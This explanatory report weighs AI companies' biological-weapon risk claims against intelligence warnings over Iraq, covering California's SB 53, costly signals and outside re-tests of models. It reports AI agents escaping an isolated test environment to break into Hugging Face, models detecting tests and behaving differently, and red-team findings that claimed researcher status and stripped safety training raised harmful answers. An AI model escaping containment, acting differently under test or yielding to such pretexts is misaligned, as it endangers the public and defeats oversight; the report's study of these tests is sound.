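### Who pays, who checks and who listens

| | AI company | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a false alarm | The company, through delays and lost customers, and researchers who lose access | Mostly other people, especially if leaders act on the warning |
| Who pays for a miss | Mostly the victims; the company pays if someone links the attack to its model | The victims, and the agency during the inquiry that follows |
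| Who can contradict a claim | Rivals, outside testers and ordinary users | Other agencies, allies and sometimes international inspectors |
| Audience | Customers, investors, regulators and the public at the same time | Ministers and presidents first; the public later, and only in part |
| Time before the truth emerges | Weeks or months for a released model's ability; perhaps never for the likelihood of an attack | Often years, and sometimes never |
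| Legal penalties for misleading claims | Up to $1 million per violation under a California law, as well as consumer and investor lawsuits | Few, although an official who knowingly lies to Congress can face prosecution |

AI companies can test one another's products, but this may correct their claims less than it seems. OpenAI would gain from showing that its model is as good at biology as Claude. It would gain much less from showing that Claude is harmless, and if it accused Anthropic of hiding a danger, people would ask about OpenAI's models as well. Competition should therefore expose a company's false claim to be ahead more reliably than an error that all the companies share. Intelligence agencies can also miss shared errors when they rely on one another's reports, as they did over Iraq.

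An agency mainly has to satisfy one group of leaders, while a company speaks to people who want to hear different things but can all read the same document. This makes it risky to tell investors that a model will transform biology while telling regulators that it has little knowledge of the subject. But the company can still stress the model's ability in a launch announcement and its safeguards in a letter to a regulator.

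Once a model is on sale, outsiders can check claims about what it can do fairly quickly, but they may never find out how likely an attack was. Ten years without an attack could mean that the danger was slight, that the safeguards worked or that people were lucky.

### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Sacks attacked, forbids some AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New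 Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The ways it lists include giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

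The rule applies to both alarming and reassuring statements, so a company could break it by inventing a frightening test result or by hiding a real one. It could also cover an executive's essay or interview, because its wording is not limited to the reports that the law requires. Predictions about future AI would be harder to challenge, because the rule concerns risk from the developer's own models.

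The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement might still break it. A company that described an inconclusive trial too confidently would probably be safe if it had published the figures, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 trial. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers added this exception while amending the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

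Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from companies above the $500 million revenue mark, though smaller developers must also obey the rule. Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes at the revenue Zvi Mowshowitz estimated for it. The fine alone would not change many decisions. But a company could face several penalties, and a public trial would hurt it more than the fine.

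Other parts of SB 53 may do more by making deception easier to discover. A company that removes material from a required document must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on the most serious safety incidents can report a false statement to the Attorney General, and the company must not punish them for it. The Legislature removed contractors from this protection, so it probably would not cover an outside scientist such as David Relman, who tested a chatbot under a confidentiality agreement.

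Large developers send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public still does not see these summaries because they are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. On this evidence, Californians are in much the same position as citizens whose government has read a secret intelligence estimate.

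*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a page on the forum LessWrong, mentions the opposite worry, that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That could well happen in interviews and blog posts, but it is less likely in system cards, because large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new model.

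### Strong models and reassuring safeguards

A company can overstate what its model can do and still understate the remaining danger, because that danger also depends on the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a biological weapon. Without safeguards, the model would significantly help 50 of them, but its filters stop 90% of these cases, so 5 people get that help. If the company claims that the model would have helped 100 people and that its filters stop 99% of these cases, it overstates the model's ability twofold but implies that only 1 person gets help instead of 5.

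An AI company's exaggerated claims about its model's power appeal to drug companies and investors, while its exaggerated claims about the model's safety appeal to regulators and insurers. Together, these claims also help a company that sells closed models argue against open-weight rivals.

California has accused OpenAI of something similar in computer security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while giving the public misleading assurances about its safeguards.

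OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta complained that accounts of the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of AI systems running amok, and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI's description is more flattering to the company, because an attack by an astonishingly capable model would be impressive as well as frightening, while one that happened because the testing environment was badly built and unmonitored would only be embarrassing.

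In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while the company says it has dealt with the Attorney General constructively. Even officials with legal powers may therefore struggle to see a company's evidence.

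California's case against OpenAI concerns hacking, so it provides no evidence about any company's biology claims. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), no court has ruled on the allegations. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53.

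### Safety staff, sales staff and executives

People inside the same company have different reasons to warn. A safety researcher who misses a dangerous ability has failed at their main job, while a false alarm may lead only to an argument with colleagues. A salesperson loses customers when the filters block harmless questions, and nobody will blame them for an epidemic. If F is 1 and M is 10 for the researcher, they want to warn at a probability of about 9%. If the figures are reversed for the salesperson, they would wait until 91%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how two honest employees could read the same test report and make opposite recommendations.

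Executives are answerable for both overstating and understating a threat, and they also have to consider investors and regulators. They make the final decision about a model, so the company's statement reflects their incentives more than the researcher's. But staff who own shares lose money when a launch goes badly, whatever their job. A safety team may also gain money and influence when its company takes a danger seriously, much as Benjamin Friedman says military organisations do.

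AI companies' employees sometimes disagree with their company in public. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who see a meaningful risk that fast progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. When American intelligence agencies disagree with each other, they can record the dissent in a National Intelligence Estimate. A system card usually presents a single company view, so outsiders rarely learn whether the safety researchers wanted a stronger warning.

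### Peter Bergen's comparison with Iraq

The journalist Peter Bergen, a vice president of the think tank New America, compared the two kinds of warning in September 2026. He thinks the talk after 2001 of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was hype, but the danger from AI and synthetic biology may be real.

1. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took the Bush administration by surprise, and it then overreacted. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn and seemed to confirm its fears, although the FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist had sent them.
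2. Terrorists never managed to build weapons of this kind that worked well. Islamic State once controlled more people than live in New York City, yet it produced only weak mustard gas and crude chlorine bombs.
3. They failed because the technical barriers were so high, and AI and synthetic biology may lower those barriers.
4. The leaders of the AI industry are giving the warnings this time, which makes the danger feel to Bergen like reality instead of "politicized hype".

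The history supports his first two premises, but there is another possible explanation for his third. Bergen observes that terrorists like simple and reliable methods. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a Florida nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters. If groups avoided biological weapons partly because guns were easier, better technical advice would change their behaviour less than Bergen fears. He has recent evidence that terrorists adopt AI. It includes interviews with former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram who had used it to plan attacks and design explosives, though none of that work involved biological weapons.

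His argument needs the fourth premise to distinguish the new warnings from the old ones, and part of that premise is convincing. Joshua Rovner found that leaders politicized intelligence when they had committed to a policy and needed to persuade a sceptical public. No president is using warnings about AI models to win support for a war, and the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025. The particular pressure that distorted the case against Iraq seems to be missing.

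Unlike the politicians who warned about Iraq's weapons, AI executives sell what they warn about, so a frightening claim about a model's ability can also advertise it. Bergen cites their June 2026 public statement that AI systems now "outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. A biotechnology company choosing a model to buy would read that claim as a recommendation.

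The statement comes from *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, published and helped to organise. The letter's next sentence describes the evidence about present-day threats as "genuinely mixed", which Bergen does not mention. The letter also warns of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will erode, which is more cautious than much of the coverage. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* emphasised that the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are rivals who have often disagreed in public. Agreement among rivals is better evidence than one company's warning, but all three companies sell powerful models and could share an interest in the claim.

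Bergen's contrast between industry and politicians also oversimplifies. The signatories include a former secretary of the US Navy and a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Semafor reported in the same article that President Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for safety inspections.

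Some of the other signatories have no AI product to sell. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which criticises exaggerated claims about AI. Relman and Kevin Esvelt, who shared their worrying conversations with The New York Times, also signed. Their support makes the letter harder to dismiss as advertising, but not everyone who signed necessarily fears AI, because the letter says that support for its proposal "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The proposal would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or make synthesis machines to check who their customers are and what they order.

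Bergen's case therefore depends more on what the models can do than on who is giving the warnings. He cites tests of 27 AI models, 15 of which supplied information beyond what was publicly available. These results would matter just as much if every AI executive were giving warnings to impress investors.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that speakers lose little or nothing by making, whether or not they are true. A "costly signal" is an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would lose too much by doing it. A company that says its model is dangerous but does nothing further is engaging in cheap talk. If it then refuses to sell the model, it gives the public some evidence that it believes the claim.

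The safeguard's price has to be in the right range. Suppose the safeguard would earn any company $30 million worth of goodwill from regulators and customers. A company that really fears an attack also expects it to prevent $100 million in future losses.

- At a cost of $20 million, both a company that fears an attack and one that does not would adopt the safeguard, so it reveals nothing.
- At a cost of $80 million, only the company that fears an attack would adopt it.
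- At a cost of $200 million, neither would, and the public might wrongly conclude that nobody in the industry is worried.

In general, a safeguard distinguishes the two companies only when it costs more than the goodwill is worth but less than the goodwill and the avoided losses are worth together. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost, but they seldom know how much the goodwill is worth.

By this standard, the AI companies gave up little by supporting the June letter, which asked Congress to place duties on DNA suppliers and machine makers, not on AI developers. Executives of DNA companies signed too, but Quartz (2026) reports that many of the largest suppliers, including two whose executives signed, already screen orders voluntarily. A legal requirement would mostly affect competitors that do not, as in Bruce Yandle's story of the bootleggers. The advantage may be small, because AEI's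 *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that suppliers can use several free screening tools. None of this counts against the proposal, which could be good even if the signatories gave up nothing by supporting it.

Anthropic's early block on almost all biology questions in Fable 5 is a better candidate for a costly signal. If biologists supplied 1% of the revenue that Mowshowitz estimates and half of them left for eight weeks (both shares are guesses), Anthropic would have lost about $51 million, or roughly 0.3% of a quarter's revenue. A company of Anthropic's size might accept that loss just to look responsible, but Anthropic might equally have been worried enough about an attack to accept a far larger one.

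Other costs that companies have mentioned are harder to interpret. Dario Amodei's list of expensive decisions includes the delay to Mythos, but if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic had little choice about several of them, those decisions reveal little about its beliefs. The government order in June that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers also reveals little about what the company believes. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause training, but keeping it at great expense would have been very strong evidence of the company's beliefs.

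Agencies can also make a claim more credible by giving something up to support it. When the United States showed its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, it also revealed to the Soviet Union how much American aircraft could see. But even a very large sacrifice proves only that whoever made it was sincere or wanted something else badly enough. More than 4,400 American service members died in the Iraq war, yet Iraq did not have the weapons that the United States had cited as a reason to invade.

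### Who pays for biology safeguards

The total cost of a safeguard can be much larger than the company's share. Suppose 10,000 biologists each pay $200 a month for a model that saves them $2,000 worth of work a month. The company blocks biology questions, and a tenth of the biologists cancel while the rest keep the model for writing and programming. The company loses $200,000 a month, while the biologists lose about $20 million worth of help, unless they can get it from a rival.

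Only the company's $200,000 is evidence of how seriously it takes the danger. The much larger loss to researchers shows how willing it was to let other people pay. This supports the anonymous biologist's complaint that Anthropic's warnings could harm legitimate research, but the filters could still be worth $20 million a month to society if they reduced the chance of an epidemic even slightly.

AI companies may also lose more than a few months of subscriptions, because a drug company that switches to a rival during a block may not come back. If biology becomes one of the most profitable uses of AI, refusing biologists will cost AI companies more, which will make it better evidence that they are sincere.

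Special access for approved customers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 and Anthropic's biology programme, lets companies keep strict filters for the public while winning back scientists. A large drug company with lawyers and a security department can probably get approval fairly easily, but a student or a small laboratory may find it much harder. AI companies also have the least to lose by turning these smaller customers away.

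## What outsiders found when they re-tested company claims

When a company gives up money for a safeguard, outsiders learn something about what it believes, but they have to test the model to find out whether that belief is correct.

### Why outsiders can test a model twice

The numbers that make up a trained model, called its parameters, stay the same until the developer changes them, so testers can put the same questions to the same version hundreds of times. The answers vary because chatbots choose their words partly at random, but a second team using the same questions and settings should get roughly the same average score. If the scores are very different, the two teams can compare their methods and find out why.

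Open-weight models are the easiest to check. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, but a university could rent a big enough machine. Reflection's own biology tests included a small planning trial that compared Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3, but no laboratory work. Anyone who doubts the result can run a larger trial without Reflection's permission, using a downloaded copy that Reflection cannot change.

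Testers may not notice if the developer of a closed model adjusts its filters or replaces the model without changing its name. They can still repeat a test if the company keeps the old version available and tells them which version they are using.

The staff of a secret weapons programme can move equipment, destroy records and clean a building before inspectors arrive, so a second inspection may examine something quite different from the first. The people in charge also want the inspectors to fail. AI testers face a milder form of this problem, because some models can detect a test and may behave differently during it. But testers can disguise their questions and try again as often as they like.

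### What inspectors could check in Iraq

Outsiders can sometimes check claims about foreign weapons too. UN inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away. The Security Council had demanded that Iraq let them into any site immediately, and the United States was threatening to invade if it refused. The team searching for missiles and chemical and biological weapons, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before leaving in March 2003.

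Several of the claims behind the war failed these checks before it began. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspectors, told the Security Council on 7 March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. They thought that Iraq had probably bought the disputed aluminium tubes for rockets, as it said, and that documents about a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. Other inspectors visited the site where the defector Curveball said there were mobile laboratories, and found a wall across the route he said the lorries used. Blix later said that tips from intelligence agencies had led his team to find anything in only three cases, and never weapons of mass destruction.

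The inspectors were able to find violations. They established that one type of Iraqi missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had destroyed dozens of these missiles by the time of the invasion.

The inspectors were best at checking specific claims about a tube, a document or a building. In less than four months they could not establish that Iraq had no biological weapons anywhere, and Blix wanted more time. They also had access that few states would grant without an army on the border. Even then, people who were sure Iraq had the weapons could explain away each failed search, as the CIA's memo about "well hidden" plants illustrates.

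### Anthropic's evidence for stricter safeguards

When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not clearly rule out the danger. Part of its evidence was a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group used basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it compared, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before.

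*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compares such trials. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It puts the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times. The internet group scored 25% on average, so the group with Opus 4 must have averaged about 63%.

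With so few people, the true effect could have been much smaller or larger than measured. Suppose each group had nine members whose scores typically differed from the group's average by 20 points. The 38-point gap between the groups would then have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If the internet group's 25% were exactly right, the uplift could be anything from about 1.7 to 3.3.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They compared what eight AI companies had published but did not test the models themselves. Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as the sign of significant additional risk, which would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went that high, because Anthropic had published neither the range of possible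 scores nor the grading rubric. They accepted that publishing some details could help an attacker, but saw no such reason to withhold the range.

About 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's used questions a computer could mark. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the published tests. Ho and Berg think a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model poses little danger, but that a high score is hard to interpret. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the hardest of the common tests, even on questions from their own specialities. A model that beats them clearly knows a lot of virology, but the test does not show whether a beginner could use that knowledge to keep cells alive in a dish or get a laboratory to work in.

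The review concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because a company can reasonably take precautions against a risk it has not proved. If Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 could turn a novice into a bioterrorist, it would have overstated the evidence. The review suggests that the weaker claim Anthropic actually made neither overstated nor understated the threat.

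Ho and Berg's main worry about incentives was that companies might test or report too little, to avoid the trouble that safeguards cause. Anthropic described ten biology tests of Opus 4, and OpenAI described four tests of o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. For most of the unpublished tests, they could do little more than "take what the labs say on trust".

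### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site's trial, in which only 5% to 7% of novices completed the core tasks, came much closer to measuring practical ability. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

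The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to handle small amounts of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Nobody taught them how to do these tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

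The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted Anthropic to introduce ASL-3 a month earlier.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which together model the production of a virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. Almost everyone had expected more successes and a bigger difference between the groups.

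| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and experienced forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes, this comparison is too small to show much about the size of any effect. The researchers decided to combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model only after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or even got in the way. It is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

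The detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA and which chemicals to use, and beginners did not know enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

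This is the best public evidence that strong test scores exaggerate how much a chatbot helps a beginner in the laboratory. It is evidence against inferring a large practical uplift from those scores, as the forecasters seem to have done. It does not show that Anthropic overstated the danger of Opus 4, because the company had said only that it could not rule the danger out. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 falls just inside the trial's interval, though that figure comes from grading written plans and the trial measured success in a laboratory.

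The trial doesn't justify much reassurance either. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The participants also had some advantages over a real attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, much stronger motivation and some training. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

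### Los Alamos and the gap between screen and bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial with a more alarming result. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group completed the work on the first attempt.

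The AI group's lead of three successes to one could be due to chance. If the model had made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would have been in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, although its counts add up to two.

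Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift but cannot measure it. They think researchers should use such trials mainly to watch how people and models work together. While preparing the study, for example, they found that a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Like Active Site's trial, this one measured practical help to novices, but it is too small to suggest that any company had overstated or understated the danger.

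AI helps beginners much more with computer tasks than with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer. Working alone, the leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test that combines biology with programming. There is therefore good outside evidence for a company's claim that its model has expert knowledge of biology, but much weaker evidence for a claim that the model gives beginners an expert's practical skills.

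Laboratory robots may narrow the gap between how well AI models do on computer-based tests and how much they help novices in the lab. In the same study as the benchmark, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to join pieces of DNA successfully. Such a robot would reduce the manual skill a novice needs, and nobody in the Active Site trial had one.

### Amazon's strict definition of danger

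Amazon was testing its own product in its study with Nemesys Insights, but the study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the rule used to reach it. For the study, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an unreleased AI model, some used a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which method each person had used.

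The researchers decided in advance what would count as "material uplift". The model had to improve plans by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. It had to do this both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised an earlier plan. The model met this standard for radiological plans but not for biological ones. Amazon says it then retrained the model, strengthened its filters and repeated the test successfully before any wider release.

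A rule with two conditions misses more real effects than a rule with one. If two independent comparisons each had an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, both would detect it only 64% of the time. "No material uplift" in biology therefore means that the model did not meet a strict standard for danger, and the true effect could be more than zero. However, Amazon set the rule beforehand and published a result that forced it to do more work, which a company determined to clear its model would have avoided.

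The study used a different model from Anthropic's, so its result does not contradict the 2.53-fold uplift. Outsiders cannot check the study's result, because Amazon did not name the model.

### Twenty-seven models and a terrorist's questions

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tested whether AI models would answer people who should not get answers. Its founder, Adam Hadley, described nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, in *Guardrails Under Test*, published in CTC Sentinel in July 2026. The testers asked each question once and did not push back when a model refused. They varied the stated purpose, so the same request might come from someone who admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no reason, or claimed to be a researcher.

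The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. About a third of all responses gave help with making a weapon or planning an attack beyond what an ordinary search would return. When users claimed to be researchers, the share of requests the models answered rose from 17% to 42%. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest.

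To measure uplift, the testers compared each model's answer with what software found when it searched the web for the same information. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on, including some for explosives. Hadley gives no separate figure for biology, so the fifteen may include models whose only new information was about explosives.

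Peter Bergen's comparison with Iraq in CTC Sentinel (2026) made these results sound more specific than they were. He wrote that the testers had asked the models about weapons of mass destruction and that a third of them had given real assistance with such an attack. In the original article, the questions covered many kinds of terrorism, and the third refers to responses, not models.

Tech Against Terrorism repeated the exercise in October with 134 models and 627 requests. Eighty-one models gave at least one complete answer, and 51 more gave some useful advice. Two news reports described these results differently, but both were accurate. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that all but two models had given useful information. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five had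 failed, which counts only the models that gave a complete answer.

A model tested on 627 dangerous requests can easily fail at least once. If it refuses 99% of such requests, and each refusal is independent of the others, it has a 99.8% chance of answering at least one of the 627. Even if it refuses 99.9%, the chance is about 47%. A single failure may matter because an attacker can keep asking, but counting the models that ever failed hides large differences between them. In the October test, people who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for people who said they were safety researchers.

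These tests suggest that some companies overstate how well their safeguards work, and so understate the remaining danger. They do not show whether the underlying models are more or less capable than the companies say. According to Tech Against Terrorism's report, quoted by CBS News, the test shows only whether a model gives the requested information, "not whether a person could act on it".

The results are clearest for open-weight models that people have altered to remove the safety training. All 13 of these that the group tested in October failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 in an altered version. A developer's refusal rate for an open-weight model applies to the version it published, so it is a poor guide to the altered versions that other people may use.

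### Tests by governments

Governments can ask for access that a non-profit would struggle to get. According to CTC Sentinel, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major AI companies to test models before release, and the agreements cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. In June 2026 the president ordered US agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models.

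The centre and the UK AI Security Institute also tested Kimi K3 together and found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Because this is a score for a named model, readers can compare it with any company's claims about hacking, but it has no bearing on claims about biology.

Biology results are harder to publish in the same form. When the UK institute reported tests of five large models in May 2024, including tests on biology and chemistry, it did not name the models. Outsiders therefore could not compare the scores with the developers' claims or tell whether a particular company had exaggerated or understated anything. A confidential test can still lead a company to fix a problem before release, but the public has to trust the government's summary, as it does with an intelligence estimate.

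### What stops outsiders from checking

The biggest obstacle for outside testers is that they need the company's permission. A closed model's safeguards block the questions they need to ask, so refusals lower the scores they get from the public version, as refusals did in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Only the company can supply a version without safeguards, and it can choose who gets one, for how long and on what conditions. David Relman's confidentiality agreement shows how such a condition can keep a worrying result from the public.

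Companies and testers often keep their questions secret too, with good reason. A published question can help an attacker or end up in the next model's training data, where the model may memorise the answer. But if a company reports 70% on its secret test and an outsider reports 50% on a different one, the outsider's test may just be harder. The two sides can check this by giving both tests to an older model that everyone can use. If the older model also scores 20 points lower on the outsider's test, the two results probably agree.

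Laboratory trials are expensive and take too long to keep up with new models. Active Site's participants worked for about 22,600 hours in total. At a guessed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would have come to about $450,000, not including the cost of the laboratory. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A company with a newer model can reply that the findings are out of date, whether they were alarming or reassuring. If it has also withdrawn the old model, nobody else can repeat the trial.

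The testers have interests as well. Two of the Active Site trial's funders each had a representative on its advisory board, which approved publication. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, which would have made it hard for a funder to change the result.

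Hadley runs both an AI company, QuantSpark AI, and the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which is asking governments to support independent safety tests, including its own. Alarming results strengthen its case. Sceptics can have commercial ties too. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue in a review of the research that nobody can say whether AI increases biorisk without a sound account of how an attack would happen and a reliable way to test it. Some of them work for Mistral and Cohere, which sell AI models, and Epoch AI found no published biology tests for some companies, including Mistral, but the argument may still be right.

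Outside checks are also less independent of one another than they look. Luca Righetti, who estimated the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, is a senior author of the Active Site trial, and the Epoch AI reviewers thank him for his comments. The field is small, and the same few experts turn up repeatedly. They could share a mistaken assumption, as Western intelligence agencies did over Iraq. But a count of who managed to grow cells depends much less on assumptions than an informant's story does.

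### Reporting standards, audits and embedded evaluators

Some of these obstacles would matter less if companies described their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga, Righetti and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for what companies should publish about their chemical and biological tests. They developed it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies.

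A company that follows STREAM gives an example question, the number of questions and how answers were marked. It names the exact version of the model, explains how testers tried to bring out its best performance and says which safeguards were on. It compares the model with people, or explains why it cannot. It also states what result would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release and whether they disagreed about what the results meant.

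If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the withheld details. This would be a weaker check than repeating the test, but stronger than a redaction with a short explanation.

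STREAM's criteria cover the quality of the report, not the test, so a thorough report on a poor test could meet them all. Its first version also deals mainly with sets of questions and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people, which provide better evidence of uplift. According to Gupta and colleagues, no company's report had met all of STREAM's criteria.

STREAM is voluntary. An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, can require a company to accept an outside audit, but what the public learns depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy could approve a company with a weak policy and badly designed tests. To verify a claim about biology, the auditor would have to rerun the tests, or at least examine the original answers and grades.

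In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, where they would work alongside staff. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators could use models without safeguards, see secret test questions and start testing a version before its release. They could also learn of tests that the company ran but never reported, which outside testing would not reveal.

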